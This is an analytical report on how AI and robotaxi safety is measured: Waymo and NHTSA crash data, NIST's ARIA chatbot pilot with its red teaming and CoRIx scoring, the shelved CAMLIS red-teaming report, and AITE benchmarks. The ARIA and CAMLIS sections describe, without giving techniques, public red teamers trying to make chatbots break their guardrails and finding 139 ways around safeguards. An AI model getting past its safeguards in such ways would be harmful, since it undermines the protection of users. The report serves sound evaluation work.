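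Teoh and colleagues counted 41 driverless Cruise crashes and 64 driverless Waymo crashes that were, or may have been, serious enough for an ordinary person to call the police. They could calculate a crash rate for Waymo, which publishes its driverless mileage by city, but not for Cruise, which stopped driverless operation in October 2023. To calculate rates for human drivers, researchers combine police crash records with the Federal Highway Administration's estimates of miles driven in each urban area.

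Several groups have asked NHTSA to collect mileage. It declined in May 2026, calling the order an "early-warning mechanism" for finding defects and saying it can ask for mileage when it investigates. That is reasonable for finding defects, since a single crash can expose a dangerous fault, but it doesn't help a city that wants to know whether a new robotaxi service crashes more per mile than its residents do. Robotaxi companies must already know how far their cars have driven, so reporting it would take them little effort. Mileage would be harder to collect for Level 2 cars, many of which can't send such data to the manufacturer.

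### How many miles it takes to show that deaths are rare

Even with mileage, rare events are hard to measure. If crashes of some kind happen independently at a constant rate *r* per mile, the probability of seeing none in *n* miles is e^(−*rn*). The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

e^(−*rn*) = 0.05, so *r* = −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*

The American average is roughly 1.1 road deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that it does better, a fleet must drive about 275 million miles without a death, the distance *n* at which 3/*n* falls below that rate. If there is one death, the fleet must drive about 430 million miles.

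Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in the Level 4 reports up to December 2024, by which time Waymo had driven about 50 million driverless miles. The upper bound on Waymo's death rate was therefore 6 per 100 million miles, more than five times the national average. The absence of fatal crashes could easily have been luck. Human drivers on comparable streets in the same cities were involved in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, so a fleet of average drivers would have had about a one-in-three chance of covering 50 million miles without a fatal crash.

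By June 2026 Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles. Even with no deaths over that distance, the statistical upper bound on its death rate would only just fall to the national average. That average is an imperfect comparison because it includes motorways and country roads. Waymo's main results combine deaths with serious injuries, so they don't settle how its death rate compares. The evidence on injury crashes is much stronger because they are far more common.

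### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

Waymo analysed those 271.3 million miles, driven in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta, and found 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. Its cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against 3.77 for the comparison group, or about 180 crashes instead of 1,020. Both rates count crashes regardless of fault.

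The comparison group is everybody who drives a passenger vehicle on surface streets in those areas, including people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. The result therefore shows that Waymo's cars do better than existing traffic, but not that they do better than a sober, attentive driver in a new car. Waymo says nobody has the mileage data needed to calculate a local crash rate for unimpaired drivers.

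Waymo makes two adjustments that raise the human rate. Based on a national estimate, it assumes that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police, which increases the human rate by nearly half. Without this adjustment, the reduction would be about 74%. Waymo also gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, because dense districts have more crashes.

The second adjustment, weighting by location, seems to matter most in San Francisco. Waymo's estimate of the injury rate for human drivers there is 6.71 per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues, who used the whole urban area and made neither adjustment, got 1.27. In Phoenix the two sources nearly agree after adjusting for unreported crashes. Weighting by location is sensible for a taxi fleet that works mostly in busy streets, but an auditor should check this step first.

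The air bag figures are a useful cross-check because Waymo made no allowance for unreported crashes in them and still found 82% fewer crashes in which an air bag went off in any vehicle. Its figure of 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths is less certain because it is based on about three Waymo crashes. Waymo takes the severity from police reports and marks a case as unknown if it can't get the report in time. Three more serious or fatal crashes would lower the reduction to about 90%.

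### What outsiders can reproduce

Waymo publishes four data files with its analysis. According to the release notes for an earlier edition (Waymo, 2025), they contain the miles driven in each city, the NHTSA report numbers of the crashes, the comparisons with human drivers, and the detailed mileage used for the location weighting. An outsider can look up each crash in NHTSA's file, check how Waymo classified it, and redo the calculations with different assumptions. Since the 2025 amendment, this has required combining NHTSA's archived file with its current one.

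Outsiders have to take some inputs on trust. The mileage comes from Waymo's own records, and no public body checks it. Waymo sometimes uses video to determine whether an air bag went off in a third vehicle. It also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car or the car was legally parked, because police data also exclude such vehicles. These exclusions are defensible, but an outsider with a redacted narrative may be unable to confirm them.

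Teoh and colleagues provide a more independent test, although they too relied on Waymo's mileage. They read every narrative and, leaving aside the cost of damaged sensors, asked whether a reasonable person would have reported the incident to the police. At least two of the three researchers had to agree, and they discussed the remaining cases. Of 736 crashes on public roads with the automation on, they judged 22% to be reportable or possibly reportable.

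Waymo's driverless cars had 1.28 such crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 police-reported crashes for human drivers, a reduction of 68% (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%). The reduction was 76% in Phoenix and 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's rate was slightly higher than the human rate, but that was based on only two crashes.

Deciding which crashes people would report is subjective, so the researchers checked their judgements against signs of police involvement in the file. These signs appeared in 68% of the crashes they had rated reportable and 16% of those they had rated not reportable. The researchers also noted that nearly half of the Waymo cars in these 64 crashes were empty. Empty cars have no occupants to injure, which explains part of the fall in injury crashes in both studies.

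Both studies therefore support the claim that Waymo's cars crash less than human drivers on the city streets where they have operated. Neither provides much evidence about other companies or other roads. Quartz (2026) reported analysts' caution that the cars drive only on urban roads Waymo has already mapped.

### Burden, misreading and the case for disclosure

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers and their suppliers, told NHTSA in May that it opposed continuing the order in its present form. It said the data lack context and don't support valid comparisons. It also argued that NHTSA underestimates the work involved, because carmakers have to screen every crash they hear about to find the few they must report. Level 2 systems were available in roughly half of new vehicles by the 2025 model year, so the workload will grow. The Alliance wanted NHTSA to drop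 Level 2 reports and shorten the 30-second window to 5 seconds.

The complaint about screening is fair, but the burden looks modest. NHTSA estimates that all the companies together spend 19,208 hours a year complying with the order, equivalent to about nine full-time jobs. Even ten times that would be only about 90 jobs in an industry that sells some 16 million vehicles a year in the United States.

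The Alliance also said that NHTSA would still get plenty of safety data without Level 2 reports, and pointed to the older early-warning reports. Those come in only once a quarter and don't identify vehicles with driver assistance. NHTSA replied that Level 2 reports had informed many investigations.

The Alliance has a point that raw crash counts can be misread. Most of the crashes that Teoh and colleagues examined were too minor for a police report, so a headline that adds them up will make robotaxis look worse than they are. Mileage data would be the obvious remedy, but the Alliance doesn't include it in its recommended changes. If NHTSA stopped publishing the reports, the public would have to rely on whatever each company chose to release, and only Waymo releases enough to calculate a crash rate.

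Safety groups want to keep the order and improve the data. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* called mandatory reporting essential to NHTSA's safety mandate. In IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president said the present system was not good enough to continuously monitor a large expansion. Teoh and colleagues recommended monthly mileage reports for each location, a ban on completely redacted narratives, and a marker for the best record of each crash. NHTSA has said only that it will consider better ways of presenting the data, and it rejected calls for independent verification because verification would delay the reports.

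Better crash data would still miss some harms. The head of NHTSA said in July 2026 that there was a "clear pattern" of self-driving cars interfering with emergency vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026). The order covers only crashes, so an operator does not have to report a robotaxi that blocks an ambulance without causing a collision. NHTSA has also declined to require reports of near misses. A separate planned NHTSA rule, listed by OMB, the White House budget office, would seek comments on repeatable driving tests for automated vehicles and on measures for tracking their safety.

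## The ARIA pilot, which tested chatbots with people

In NIST's programme for Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA), people talk to chatbots, and others judge how the conversations went. Face recognition software either matches the right photograph or doesn't, but the quality of a chatbot's answer often depends on who asked. For example, a recipe with peanuts is harmless unless the reader is allergic to them.

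ARIA has had one round of testing, a pilot called ARIA 0.1. Five organisations submitted seven applications, according to NIST's report *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, November 2025). Each application was a chatbot set up for a particular job, which NIST could reach through the developer's programming interface. Entry was voluntary. In 2024 the programme's then lead told AFCEA, a military communications association, that NIST would test a small number of applications from teams that had signed up. NIST's *ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan* (2024) required each application to go through all three levels of testing.

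### Spoilers, recipes and travel plans as stand-ins

The pilot had three scenarios, each a harmless substitute for a more serious risk. NIST (2025) explained the substitutions in its instructions to testers:

- In TV Spoilers, the chatbot discusses a television series without giving away the plot. Spoilers stand in for information that a system should keep to itself, such as personal data, company secrets and dangerous instructions.
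- In Meal Planner, it suggests food that fits the user's diet and preferences. This stands in for the risks of personalised AI, such as harmful bias.
- In Pathfinder, it plans a trip. Invented landmarks and impossible routes, such as a drive from San Diego to Honolulu, stand in for false statements made with confidence.

Substitutes let members of the public attack a chatbot without producing anything dangerous, and let NIST publish the tasks in full. They are informative only if a system handles the substitute much as it would handle what it stands for, which is doubtful for spoilers. Developers train their models hard to refuse requests for help with weapons and have little reason to do the same for the ending of *Friends*, so a chatbot that reveals the plot may still withhold dangerous information reliably.

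The meal planner is a weaker substitute for a test of bias, because a chatbot that forgets a nut allergy has failed to follow an instruction, while bias usually means treating people differently without being asked to. The scenario does not compare the answers given to different groups of users, so a civil rights group can learn little about discrimination from it. Pathfinder is the most convincing of the three because it tests directly for confident falsehoods, such as an invented museum.

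For each scenario, NIST defined a guardrail, a rule about what the chatbot may tell the user and what it must withhold. A chatbot violates the guardrail if it releases prohibited content or withholds permitted content. Counting both prevents a chatbot from getting a perfect score by refusing to discuss television at all. However, a "yes" for a violation doesn't show whether the chatbot leaked content or was too cautious, which a privacy group would want to know.

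### Preset prompts, attackers and ordinary users

At the first level, model testing, the chatbot received a fixed list of three prompts about television, eight about meals and five about travel. The travel prompts start with a weekend trip from Gaithersburg to Baltimore by public transport, then move on to how the plan changes if one of the party uses a wheelchair. Such a script takes little effort to run, and anyone can repeat it on another chatbot. But sixteen prompts cover very little of what people ask, and since NIST has published them, a developer could now train a model to answer them well.

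The second level was red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a system fail. NIST worked with the non-profit Humane Intelligence, which opened the online exercise to any adult living in the United States. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025), the organisers' own account, reports that 457 people enrolled in September and October 2024. Participants tried to get as many violations as possible out of three language models. NIST then asked them in a questionnaire how many attacks they had tried, how many had worked and how much effort it took.

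Open recruitment brings in people who think of attacks that a company's own staff would not. It also makes the result hard to repeat, because a second group of 457 people might have produced quite different figures. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that a red team's make-up, instructions, number of rounds and tools can all change the outcome considerably, and that a team's failure to find a problem doesn't mean the risk is low.

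At the third level, field testing, ordinary users chatted with an application about any topic they liked before each scenario. They then planned a meal or a trip of their choice, for as long as they wanted, and filled in a questionnaire. It asked them to rate the information on seven-point scales, such as inaccurate to accurate, and to say how likely they were to cook the meal or take the trip.

That last question is valuable because bad advice does the most harm when somebody acts on it, and an automated benchmark cannot measure whether people will. But users are poor judges of accuracy. Someone who has never been to Baltimore may be satisfied with directions to a museum that doesn't exist. NIST therefore also had trained annotators read the conversations.

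### What the annotators decided, and how far they agreed

Seven annotators made 1,582 annotations across 508 dialogues. Four of them made 964 judgements about risk, nearly two per dialogue on average. Pairs of annotators made 391 judgements on how useful the dialogue was, 100 on the chatbot's style, 65 on the quality of the content and 62 on how the conversation unfolded. The judgements about content therefore cover at most 13% of the dialogues.

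The most important question in the risk category was whether the chatbot had violated its guardrail. NIST published two sets of answers:

| Answer | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 185 | 49 |
| No | 445 | 218 |
| Unable to determine | 111 | none listed |
| Question not reached | 223 | none listed |

Annotators skipped the question if they had answered "no" or "unable to determine" to the previous one. In NIST's slides *ARIA Annotation*, a stage of feedback and calibration comes between the annotators' first judgements and the final quality check. Calibration in this kind of work usually means that annotators compare their answers and agree on how to read the question.

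Before calibration, annotators who reached the question of whether a violation had occurred could not decide in 15% of cases (111 of 741). They were judging spoilers, recipes and bus routes, and they had a written definition of a violation. Harmful bias or manipulation would probably be harder to judge.

Among the definite answers, the share of violations fell from 29% (185 of 630) to 18% (49 of 267). The annotators may have decided that some apparent violations were not violations. But the number of definite answers also fell by more than half, so NIST may have merged several judgements of the same dialogue into one, or calibrated only some of the dialogues. The totals are compatible with any of these three explanations. The first would be the most worrying for anyone relying on a single annotator.

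Totals cannot establish how far the judges agreed either. Two annotators could each find violations in 50 of the same 100 dialogues and never pick the same one. To measure agreement, someone has to compare their answers dialogue by dialogue and allow for luck. A common statistic for this is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of dialogues on which two judges agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If both judges said "yes" at random 29% of the time, they would agree on 0.29² + 0.71², or about 59% of dialogues. Agreement of 80% would then give a kappa of about 0.5. At the calibrated rate of 18%, chance agreement rises to about 70%, and the same 80% gives a kappa of about 0.3. An auditor who wants to reuse ARIA's annotation scheme should ask for kappa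 before and after calibration.

In some of the 508 dialogues people were trying to break the guardrails, and in others they were planning dinner. A different mixture would produce a different percentage, so 18% is not a general failure rate for chatbots.

### How the Contextual Robustness Index works

NIST combines the annotators' judgements and the testers' answers in the Contextual Robustness Index (CoRIx). It converts every answer to a scale from 0 to 10, where higher means riskier, and arranges the results as a tree, with individual answers at the bottom and each level summarising the one below. According to *ARIA Participation and CoRIx*, NIST planned to cover seven characteristics of trustworthy AI, but the pilot covered only whether a system is "valid and reliable". This means roughly that the system does what it is meant to do and keeps doing it.

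*Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025), a paper by members of the NIST team, presents the trees for three applications. The trees draw on 19 field testers, 51 red teamers and 196 annotated sessions. Application A used a proprietary language model, B used an open-source one, and C used an open-source model that its developer had trained further.

| Score (0 to 10, higher is riskier) | A: travel | B: television | C: meals |
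|---|---|---|---|
| Preset prompts: annotators | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red teaming: annotators | 3.52 | 3.75 | 3.74 |
| Red teaming: testers | 2.24 | 3.34 | 3.05 |
| Red teaming: combined | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field testing: annotators | 3.06 | 3.58 | 3.56 |
| Field testing: testers | 1.67 | 5.00 | 2.03 |
| Field testing: combined | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |
| Overall | 2.88 | 4.29 | 6.30 |

For Application A, the calculation takes the mean of the annotators' and testers' scores at each level of testing, then the highest of the three levels:

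red teaming = (3.52 + 2.24) / 2 = 2.88

overall = max(0.72, 2.88, 2.36) = 2.88

The preset prompts have no tester scores because a single engineer typically ran the script. Greenberg and colleagues confirm that the score at the top of each tree is a maximum and the scores below it are means, except for some of the field-testing scores, which are medians. Recalculating all three trees from the scores for individual questions reproduces the published figures, to within rounding, if the median is applied only to the field testers' questionnaires.

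### What averages and maximums hide

An average can hide a serious failure among minor ones. On the preset prompts, Application A scored 3.00 for guardrail violations but close to zero on the four other questions, so its score for that level is only 0.72. In red teaming, guardrail violations are one of eight questions in the annotators' average, and that average makes up half of the combined score. If the red teamers had broken A's guardrails every time, raising this item from 3.87 to 10 with nothing else changed, A's combined score would have risen only from 2.88 to 3.26.

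The same eight questions include whether the dialogue sounded natural. A travel planner can sound stilted and still be reliable, and few people would give its tone the same weight as whether it follows safety rules. NIST plans to explore giving the questions different weights.

Using the median can also change the result. Application B's field testers gave it 5.00 on three of five questions, 1.67 on one and 0 on another, for a median of 5.00 and a mean of 3.33. With the mean, B's field-testing score would have been 3.46 and its overall score 3.55 instead of 4.29. Red teaming would have replaced field testing as B's weakest level.

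Even the 5.00 is less alarming than it looks. The seven-point questionnaire scale was converted to run from 0 to 10, so each step is worth 1.67 points and 5.00 is the middle box. Greenberg and colleagues suggest that B's score may reflect dissatisfied users, but it could equally mean that the typical tester was indifferent. On the four-point scale, answering "disagree" when asked whether the chatbot broke the rules scores 3.33 points of risk, and only "strongly disagree" scores zero. Applications A and C both scored 3.33 on that question.

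Taking the maximum of the three levels makes sense for risk, because an average would let good behaviour on preset prompts offset bad behaviour with real users. However, the overall score then depends entirely on one level. Application C's 6.30 comes from the preset prompts, and Greenberg and colleagues warn that the high scores behind it arise from small samples. C did far better with people, scoring 3.39 in red teaming and 2.80 in field testing. Even if its developer had fixed every problem that the red teamers and field testers found, its overall score would still be 6.30.

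A maximum also tends to exaggerate risk when the measurements are noisy, because it tends to select a score that error has pushed upward. If the true risk were the same at all three levels and each measurement had an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation σ, the highest score would on average be about 0.85σ too high. NIST published no error estimates for the scores, so nobody can correct for this.

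For low-value information, the three applications scored 7.41, 7.42 and 7.42 in field testing, and all three scored 4.69 in red teaming. They used different models for different tasks, so it is very unlikely that they padded their answers to the same degree. NIST may have pooled the data or filled in missing values, because it had only 65 judgements of content. This item can't be used to distinguish between the applications, yet it makes up about a third of the annotators' total in each field test.

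Most of these problems are visible only because NIST published the whole tree. Mark Przybocki, who heads the NIST division responsible for ARIA, said in GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* that a single number is "often insufficient" to describe a system's performance. The lower levels of the tree are more useful than the top. They show a developer that red teamers got past A's guardrails more often than the preset prompts did, which a headline score of 2.88 would not reveal.

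### Anonymous results and a reusable method

NIST has not named the applications, so a buyer or journalist cannot use the scores to judge a product the way they can use NIST's face recognition tables. Greenberg and colleagues say that comparisons between the applications are not meaningful, because each used a different model for a different task and the scores do not account for uncertainty. Application A's low score may mean that its model was better, that planning a trip is easier than avoiding spoilers, or neither. To separate the two effects, NIST would have to run the same models on all three tasks.

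NIST also has yet to validate CoRIx, and Greenberg and colleagues list formal validation as work still to do. In the pilot, the team decided which questions counted towards "valid and reliable" after the testing was over. They could have chosen questions that gave tidy results, even unintentionally. NIST says it can choose the questions at the design stage in future.

These limits matter less if the pilot is treated as a trial of the method, as NIST presents it. NIST's August 2024 plan said that ARIA was not meant for oversight or certification. A company that advertised a low CoRIx score as federal approval would be misusing the score.

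Outsiders can reuse much of the method. NIST has published the prompts, the testers' instructions and the questionnaires, so a consumer group could put a named meal planner through the same scenario. Greenberg and colleagues also released code that calculates the scores and draws the trees. They supplied it with example data rather than participants' data, citing the need to protect participants.

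The conversations themselves are harder to get. According to NIST's *ARIA Design Document*, in December 2024 the agency planned to release anonymised dialogues after each series of evaluations. In June 2026 the programme's resource page, NIST's *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI*, listed plans, agreements, software and workshop slides, but no dialogues. Outsiders can check NIST's arithmetic without the dialogues, but they need them to check the annotators' judgement. Dialogues about recipes and sitcoms should be fairly easy to anonymise, so the case for releasing them is strong.

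### A manual for organisations to run their own tests

In 2024, the programme's lead told AFCEA that NIST intended to add more scenarios and continue its evaluations in spring 2025. But the pilot report did not come out until November 2025, about a year after the testing, and in June 2026 the resource page still listed only material from the pilot. By then the models were well out of date. In March 2026, NIST described ARIA as a source of resources for organisations that want to evaluate their own systems.

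On 18 September 2026, NIST published the *ARIA Evaluation Planning Manual*, in which Theodore Jensen, Przybocki and colleagues set out the components of an ARIA-style evaluation. Six weeks earlier, NIST had published a draft of a more general framework, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026).

The change of direction lets a hospital test a chatbot with its own patients and the questions they really ask, which NIST could never do for every hospital. An outside auditor could also follow the same manual for a client. But a vendor that runs the evaluation itself is carrying out a first-party audit, which is open to the usual doubts because the vendor chooses the scenarios, recruits the testers and decides what to publish.

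Przybocki also said that future versions would let agencies and industries tailor the scores to their own tolerance for risk. A bank and a games company may well need different weights. But a vendor could also choose weights that raise its product's score, so an auditor should ask for the full tree and proof that the vendor fixed the weights before testing began.

Cost is another obstacle. Greenberg and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of evaluation may need a substantial initial investment in red teaming and studies with human subjects. Large companies and government departments can afford that more easily than advocacy groups.

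### The red-teaming report that never came out

The pilot led to a second exercise, whose results would have interested outsiders more. In October 2024, Humane Intelligence and a government partner held a red-teaming event at CAMLIS, a conference on machine learning and information security in Arlington, Virginia. Kennedy and colleagues say they drew the participants from the 30 highest scorers in the ARIA exercise and divided them into two teams. The teams attacked products submitted by four companies, looking for six categories of harm. They also assessed how useful NIST's list of generative AI risks, AI 600-1, was as a guide for red teaming.

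The magazine WIRED revealed in August 2025 that the resulting report had never been published. The Decoder's summary of WIRED's findings, *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, describes the event as part of ARIA and gives the number of participants as about 40. It lists the targets as Meta's language model Llama, Anote's AI modelling platform, Synthesia's avatar generator, and a security product from Robust Intelligence, which Cisco now owns. The participants found 139 new ways around the systems' safeguards and judged some categories in AI 600-1 too vague to be useful in practice.

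One participant confirmed part of this in a blog post, *unofficial publication* (2025). They wrote that "the report we wrote" had never appeared, and invited readers to draw their own conclusions from the date, January 2025.

People familiar with the matter told WIRED that the reason was to avoid a clash with the incoming Trump administration. One participant suspected hostility to work on diversity, equity and inclusion, and another theory was that the government had turned its attention to weapons of mass destruction. A former NIST employee said that it had already been "very difficult" to release such studies under President Biden. NIST and the Department of Commerce declined to comment.

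The political explanation is plausible, but it depends on anonymous sources and does not establish who made the decision. If officials shelved the report to avoid offending Trump's incoming administration, which took office on 20 January 2025, they were probably anticipating an objection rather than following an order.

Security could have justified some delay, because a list of 139 working attacks on named products would help attackers. Researchers usually give companies time to fix such flaws before publishing them. Company representatives attended the event, so the companies could have started on fixes at once. NIST could also have left out the attacks and published the criticism of AI 600-1, which would have helped every organisation that uses the document.

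Vendors in NIST's face recognition tests agree in advance that NIST will publish their results by name, which makes a bad result much harder to hide. The CAMLIS exercise evidently had no such commitment that outsiders could enforce. When Kennedy and colleagues described the exercise in a paper at the same conference a year later, they named none of the four companies and referred to the agency only as an "undisclosed U.S. government partner".

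## AITE, which tests models on unseen data

NIST's Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE) is a voluntary programme that scores AI models on data their developers have never seen. NIST (2026) announced it on 27 July. NIST promises public results for named models, as it does for the face recognition tests but not for ARIA. It also lets outsiders supply the test data.

Participants can submit a model, or an unpublished dataset with a task to perform on it, such as deciding whether an X-ray shows a fracture. NIST runs the models on the data, scores the answers and posts the results. Data providers find out how well leading models do their task without having to build a test system, and model providers can compare their models with others under the same conditions.

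### How memorised questions inflate a score

Google DeepMind (2026) compares contamination to an exam whose questions the candidate has already seen. Suppose a model can answer 60% of a benchmark's questions by its own ability, but has memorised the answers to a fifth of them from its training data. It gets all the memorised questions right and 60% of the rest:

0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.68

If *a* is a model's true ability and *m* is the share of questions it has memorised, its score is *m* + (1 − *m*)*a*, which is *m*(1 − *a*) too high. Weaker models therefore gain more from memorising the same share. Memorising a fifth of the questions adds 8 points to a model with 60% ability but only 2 points to one with 90%. The weaker model would then score 68% and rank above a model with 65% ability that had memorised nothing.

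The score alone doesn't show how much of the test a model has memorised. A score of 68% could come from a model with 68% ability that has memorised nothing, or from one with 36% ability that has memorised half the test. This calculation assumes, for simplicity, that the memorised questions are of average difficulty and that the model always recalls them correctly. A longer test doesn't help, because the confidence interval only accounts for random variation.

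### Quantum dots, gene variants and emergencies

AITE started with three tests. In each, the model receives one or more images with text and replies in text. In mid-August 2026, NIST's *AITE Test Results* listed scores for only one model, "Example Model 1". NIST's *AITE Overview* describes it as an open-source model released in autumn 2025. Lower scores are better in all three tests. The last column gives the score of a program that does not use the images.

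| Test | Data | Example model's score (95% confidence interval) | Score without looking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum dots | 641 images | 0.27 (0.24 to 0.30) | 0.22 or less |
| Genome variants | 10,000 images | 0.56 (0.55 to 0.57) | 0.50 |
| Public safety events | 3,000 sets of three video frames | 0.07 (0.03 to 0.10) | 1.00 |

Quantum dots are tiny semiconductor structures that trap electrons and could be used in quantum computers. Tuning them takes expert judgement, which NIST would like to automate. The model sees part of a chart of a device's electrical response and gives the probabilities that it shows no dot, a single dot or a double dot. In the test specification, NIST (2026) defines the score as the mean squared difference between these probabilities and the reference ones. If the correct answer is certain and the model gives each option a probability of one third, its error is

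[(2/3)² + (1/3)² + (1/3)²] / 3 = 2/9 ≈ 0.22

The example model did worse than this, but it may still have learned something from the images. A model that is always completely confident and is right 60% of the time also scores about 0.27, because each mistake scores 2/3. Since the score penalises overconfidence, an auditor would also want to know how often the answer the model rated most likely was correct.

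In the genomics test, the model sees an image of DNA sequencing data and a list of places where the person's DNA supposedly differs from a reference genome. It must decide whether the whole list is correct. NIST (2026) defines the score as the average of two error rates, one for accepting faulty lists and one for rejecting correct ones. A model that always gives the same answer has error rates of 0 and 100%, so it scores 0.50. The example model did worse, and reversing all its answers would have improved its score to 0.44. NIST deliberately chose difficult regions of the genome, so the result is weak evidence of how the model would perform on easier ones.

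The public safety test uses scripted videos, mostly filmed from a distance. The model must decide whether three frames show evidence of an emergency. NIST (2026) assumes that 1% of cases are real events, and it sets the cost of a false alarm at 20 times the cost of a miss. The score is then

miss rate + β × false alarm rate, where β = 20 × 0.99/0.01 = 1,980

With at most 3,000 cases, a single false alarm would add at least 0.66 to the score. If NIST used this formula, the example model's score of 0.07 means it raised no false alarms and missed about 7% of events.

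It is odd to assign a missed emergency a twentieth of the cost of a dispatcher's unnecessary look at some pictures. NIST may have swapped the two costs. Part of the specification evidently comes from a test of recognising people, since it refers to matching a "target individual", and such a mistake would be easy to make when reusing text. With the costs reversed, β would be 4.95, and the same score would allow a false alarm rate of up to 1.4%. NIST could settle the question by publishing the two error rates separately.

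AITE's three tests measure skill at specialised tasks. None checks whether a model behaves safely, although Defense One's *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* described AITE as focused on safety analysis. The FAQ in NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* warns against expecting models to perform similarly on other data.

### Who may join and what NIST publishes

Anyone who accepts the rules may take part, but NIST has limited capacity at first. The NIST (2026) road map sets out four phases. In the current phase, NIST will accept "a very limited number" of further tests and models while it practises working with outsiders. In the second, it will accept a small number and try more kinds of task. In the third, it will accept a large number, and in the fourth it will keep expanding over the long term. NIST eventually wants hundreds of tests and a fully automated system. It has set no dates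 for the later phases, which depend on its capacity and on how many people want to take part.

The road map promises a public leaderboard giving each model's name, its scores and their uncertainty. The overview adds that NIST will identify the organisations that submit models and publish a general analysis at least once a year. The wording may leave a gap, because the overview promises results for "all submitted systems" while the road map promises them for each "eligible" model and doesn't define "eligible". An auditor should ask whether a developer can withdraw a model after seeing a bad score. NIST also hasn't named the example model, which sets an unhelpful precedent.

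On advertising, the FAQ says only that nobody should present a NIST report as an endorsement. Participants must also sign an agreement, which the overview and the FAQ mention but don't reproduce. Its terms probably resemble those of NIST's other programmes, which are stricter than the FAQ. NIST's GenAI programme lets participants make public statements about their own results but forbids them to use their rankings, or NIST's name, in advertising. NIST's *Speaker Recognition Sequestered Evaluation Participation Agreement* (2024), which covers another test on hidden data, has much the same terms on named results and disclaimers as the face recognition agreement, and also forbids companies to use NIST's name in advertisements. Companies do not always follow such terms, as IDEMIA's press release showed.

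The rules are least clear for closed models, whose developers keep the parameters secret and usually let customers use the model only through the developers' servers. According to the FAQ, NIST accepts any model that fits its programming interface and meets its criteria, so it doesn't exclude closed models. NIST also promises to protect submitted models as controlled unclassified information, a federal category for sensitive but unclassified material. This suggests that developers hand over the model itself.

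Neither the FAQ nor the road map explains whether NIST would instead send its questions to a developer's servers. Many companies would prefer that, but the test images would then leave NIST's control, and a developer could keep them and train its next model on them. Anyone using the leaderboard to compare a closed model with an open one should find out how NIST ran each.

### Could an advocacy group bring its own test?

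Under the published rules, a disability group with 1,000 unpublished photographs of street crossings could, for example, use AITE to test which models can tell whether a wheelchair user could cross. The task fits the format of the existing tests, and the dataset would be larger than the quantum one. Even 641 yes-or-no questions would give a margin of error of about 4 percentage points on a score of 60%. The group would need reliable reference answers, a description of how it had checked them, and a scoring method.

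A civil rights organisation could submit pairs of job applications that differ only in the applicant's name and measure how often a model ranks one above the other. It would have to propose that measure itself, because all three existing tests report only overall scores, not separate figures for different groups of people.

However, it would have no right to a place. In the early phases, NIST will choose data providers by how easy their tests are to add and how much impact it expects from them. No advocacy group or independent auditor appears to have supplied a dataset so far. The specifications for the three tests name no outside organisation as the source of the data, and one of the people responsible for the quantum test, Justyna Zwolak, is a NIST mathematician.

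The group would also depend on which models were available. NIST tells data providers that they will receive measurements of "top models", but no developer has to submit one. NIST intends to include open-source models, and it could test any open-weight model without the developer's help, because anyone can download and run the model's parameters. It needs the company's cooperation to test the leading closed models.

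NIST says companies that submit models to AITE will see results on "an increasing number of datasets and tasks", which implies that it will run submitted models on tests added later. A company's model could then appear on a public leaderboard for a task designed by a consumer group. This would be a real advance on voluntary testing in which the developer chooses the test, but it depends on NIST accepting such tests and on companies submitting their models and staying in the programme.

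Some groups may be unwilling to give their data to a federal agency. An organisation that represents immigrants, for instance, might have case files that would make an excellent test of legal advice but could expose its clients. NIST's statements about security also differ slightly. NIST promises in its FAQ to protect all submitted data as controlled unclassified information, while the road map lists adequate security for controlled unclassified operational data among the aims for the finished programme.

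### Tests in which both sides keep their secrets

CAISI is studying a method that wouldn't require the group to hand over its files. In March 2026 it signed a research agreement with OpenMined, a non-profit that develops open-source software for organisations that want to compute together without sharing their data. According to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026), the two organisations will use OpenMined's program PySyft to study evaluations in which the model, the data or the benchmark has to stay confidential. CAISI expects the work to inform voluntary standards, including standards for measuring AI's effect on productivity. The announcement reports no results and doesn't say whether CAISI would publish the scores from such evaluations.

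PySyft can work with a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer whose contents are hidden even from the machine's owner. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, describe a 2024 trial by OpenMined, the AI company Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute. It went as follows:

1. The model's owner and the owner of the test questions each put their secret material on their own server, along with a fake version in the same format.
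2. A researcher wrote the test program using the fakes, and specified how it could use the real material and who would receive the results.
3. Both owners read the program and the conditions, then signed their approval. Neither saw the other's secrets.
4. The enclave's hardware signed a record of the software loaded on it, and an outside service checked the signature. This is called attestation.
5. The servers sent the model and the questions to the enclave in encrypted form. The enclave ran the test and sent the results only to the people approved to see them.
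6. The enclave deleted what remained and shut down.

The whole process took 28 minutes. The transfer and the test took just over one minute, and people spent the rest preparing the test and agreeing on it. The trial used GPT-2, an old public model, and five rows of a public biology dataset, so it tested the procedure without putting real secrets at risk.

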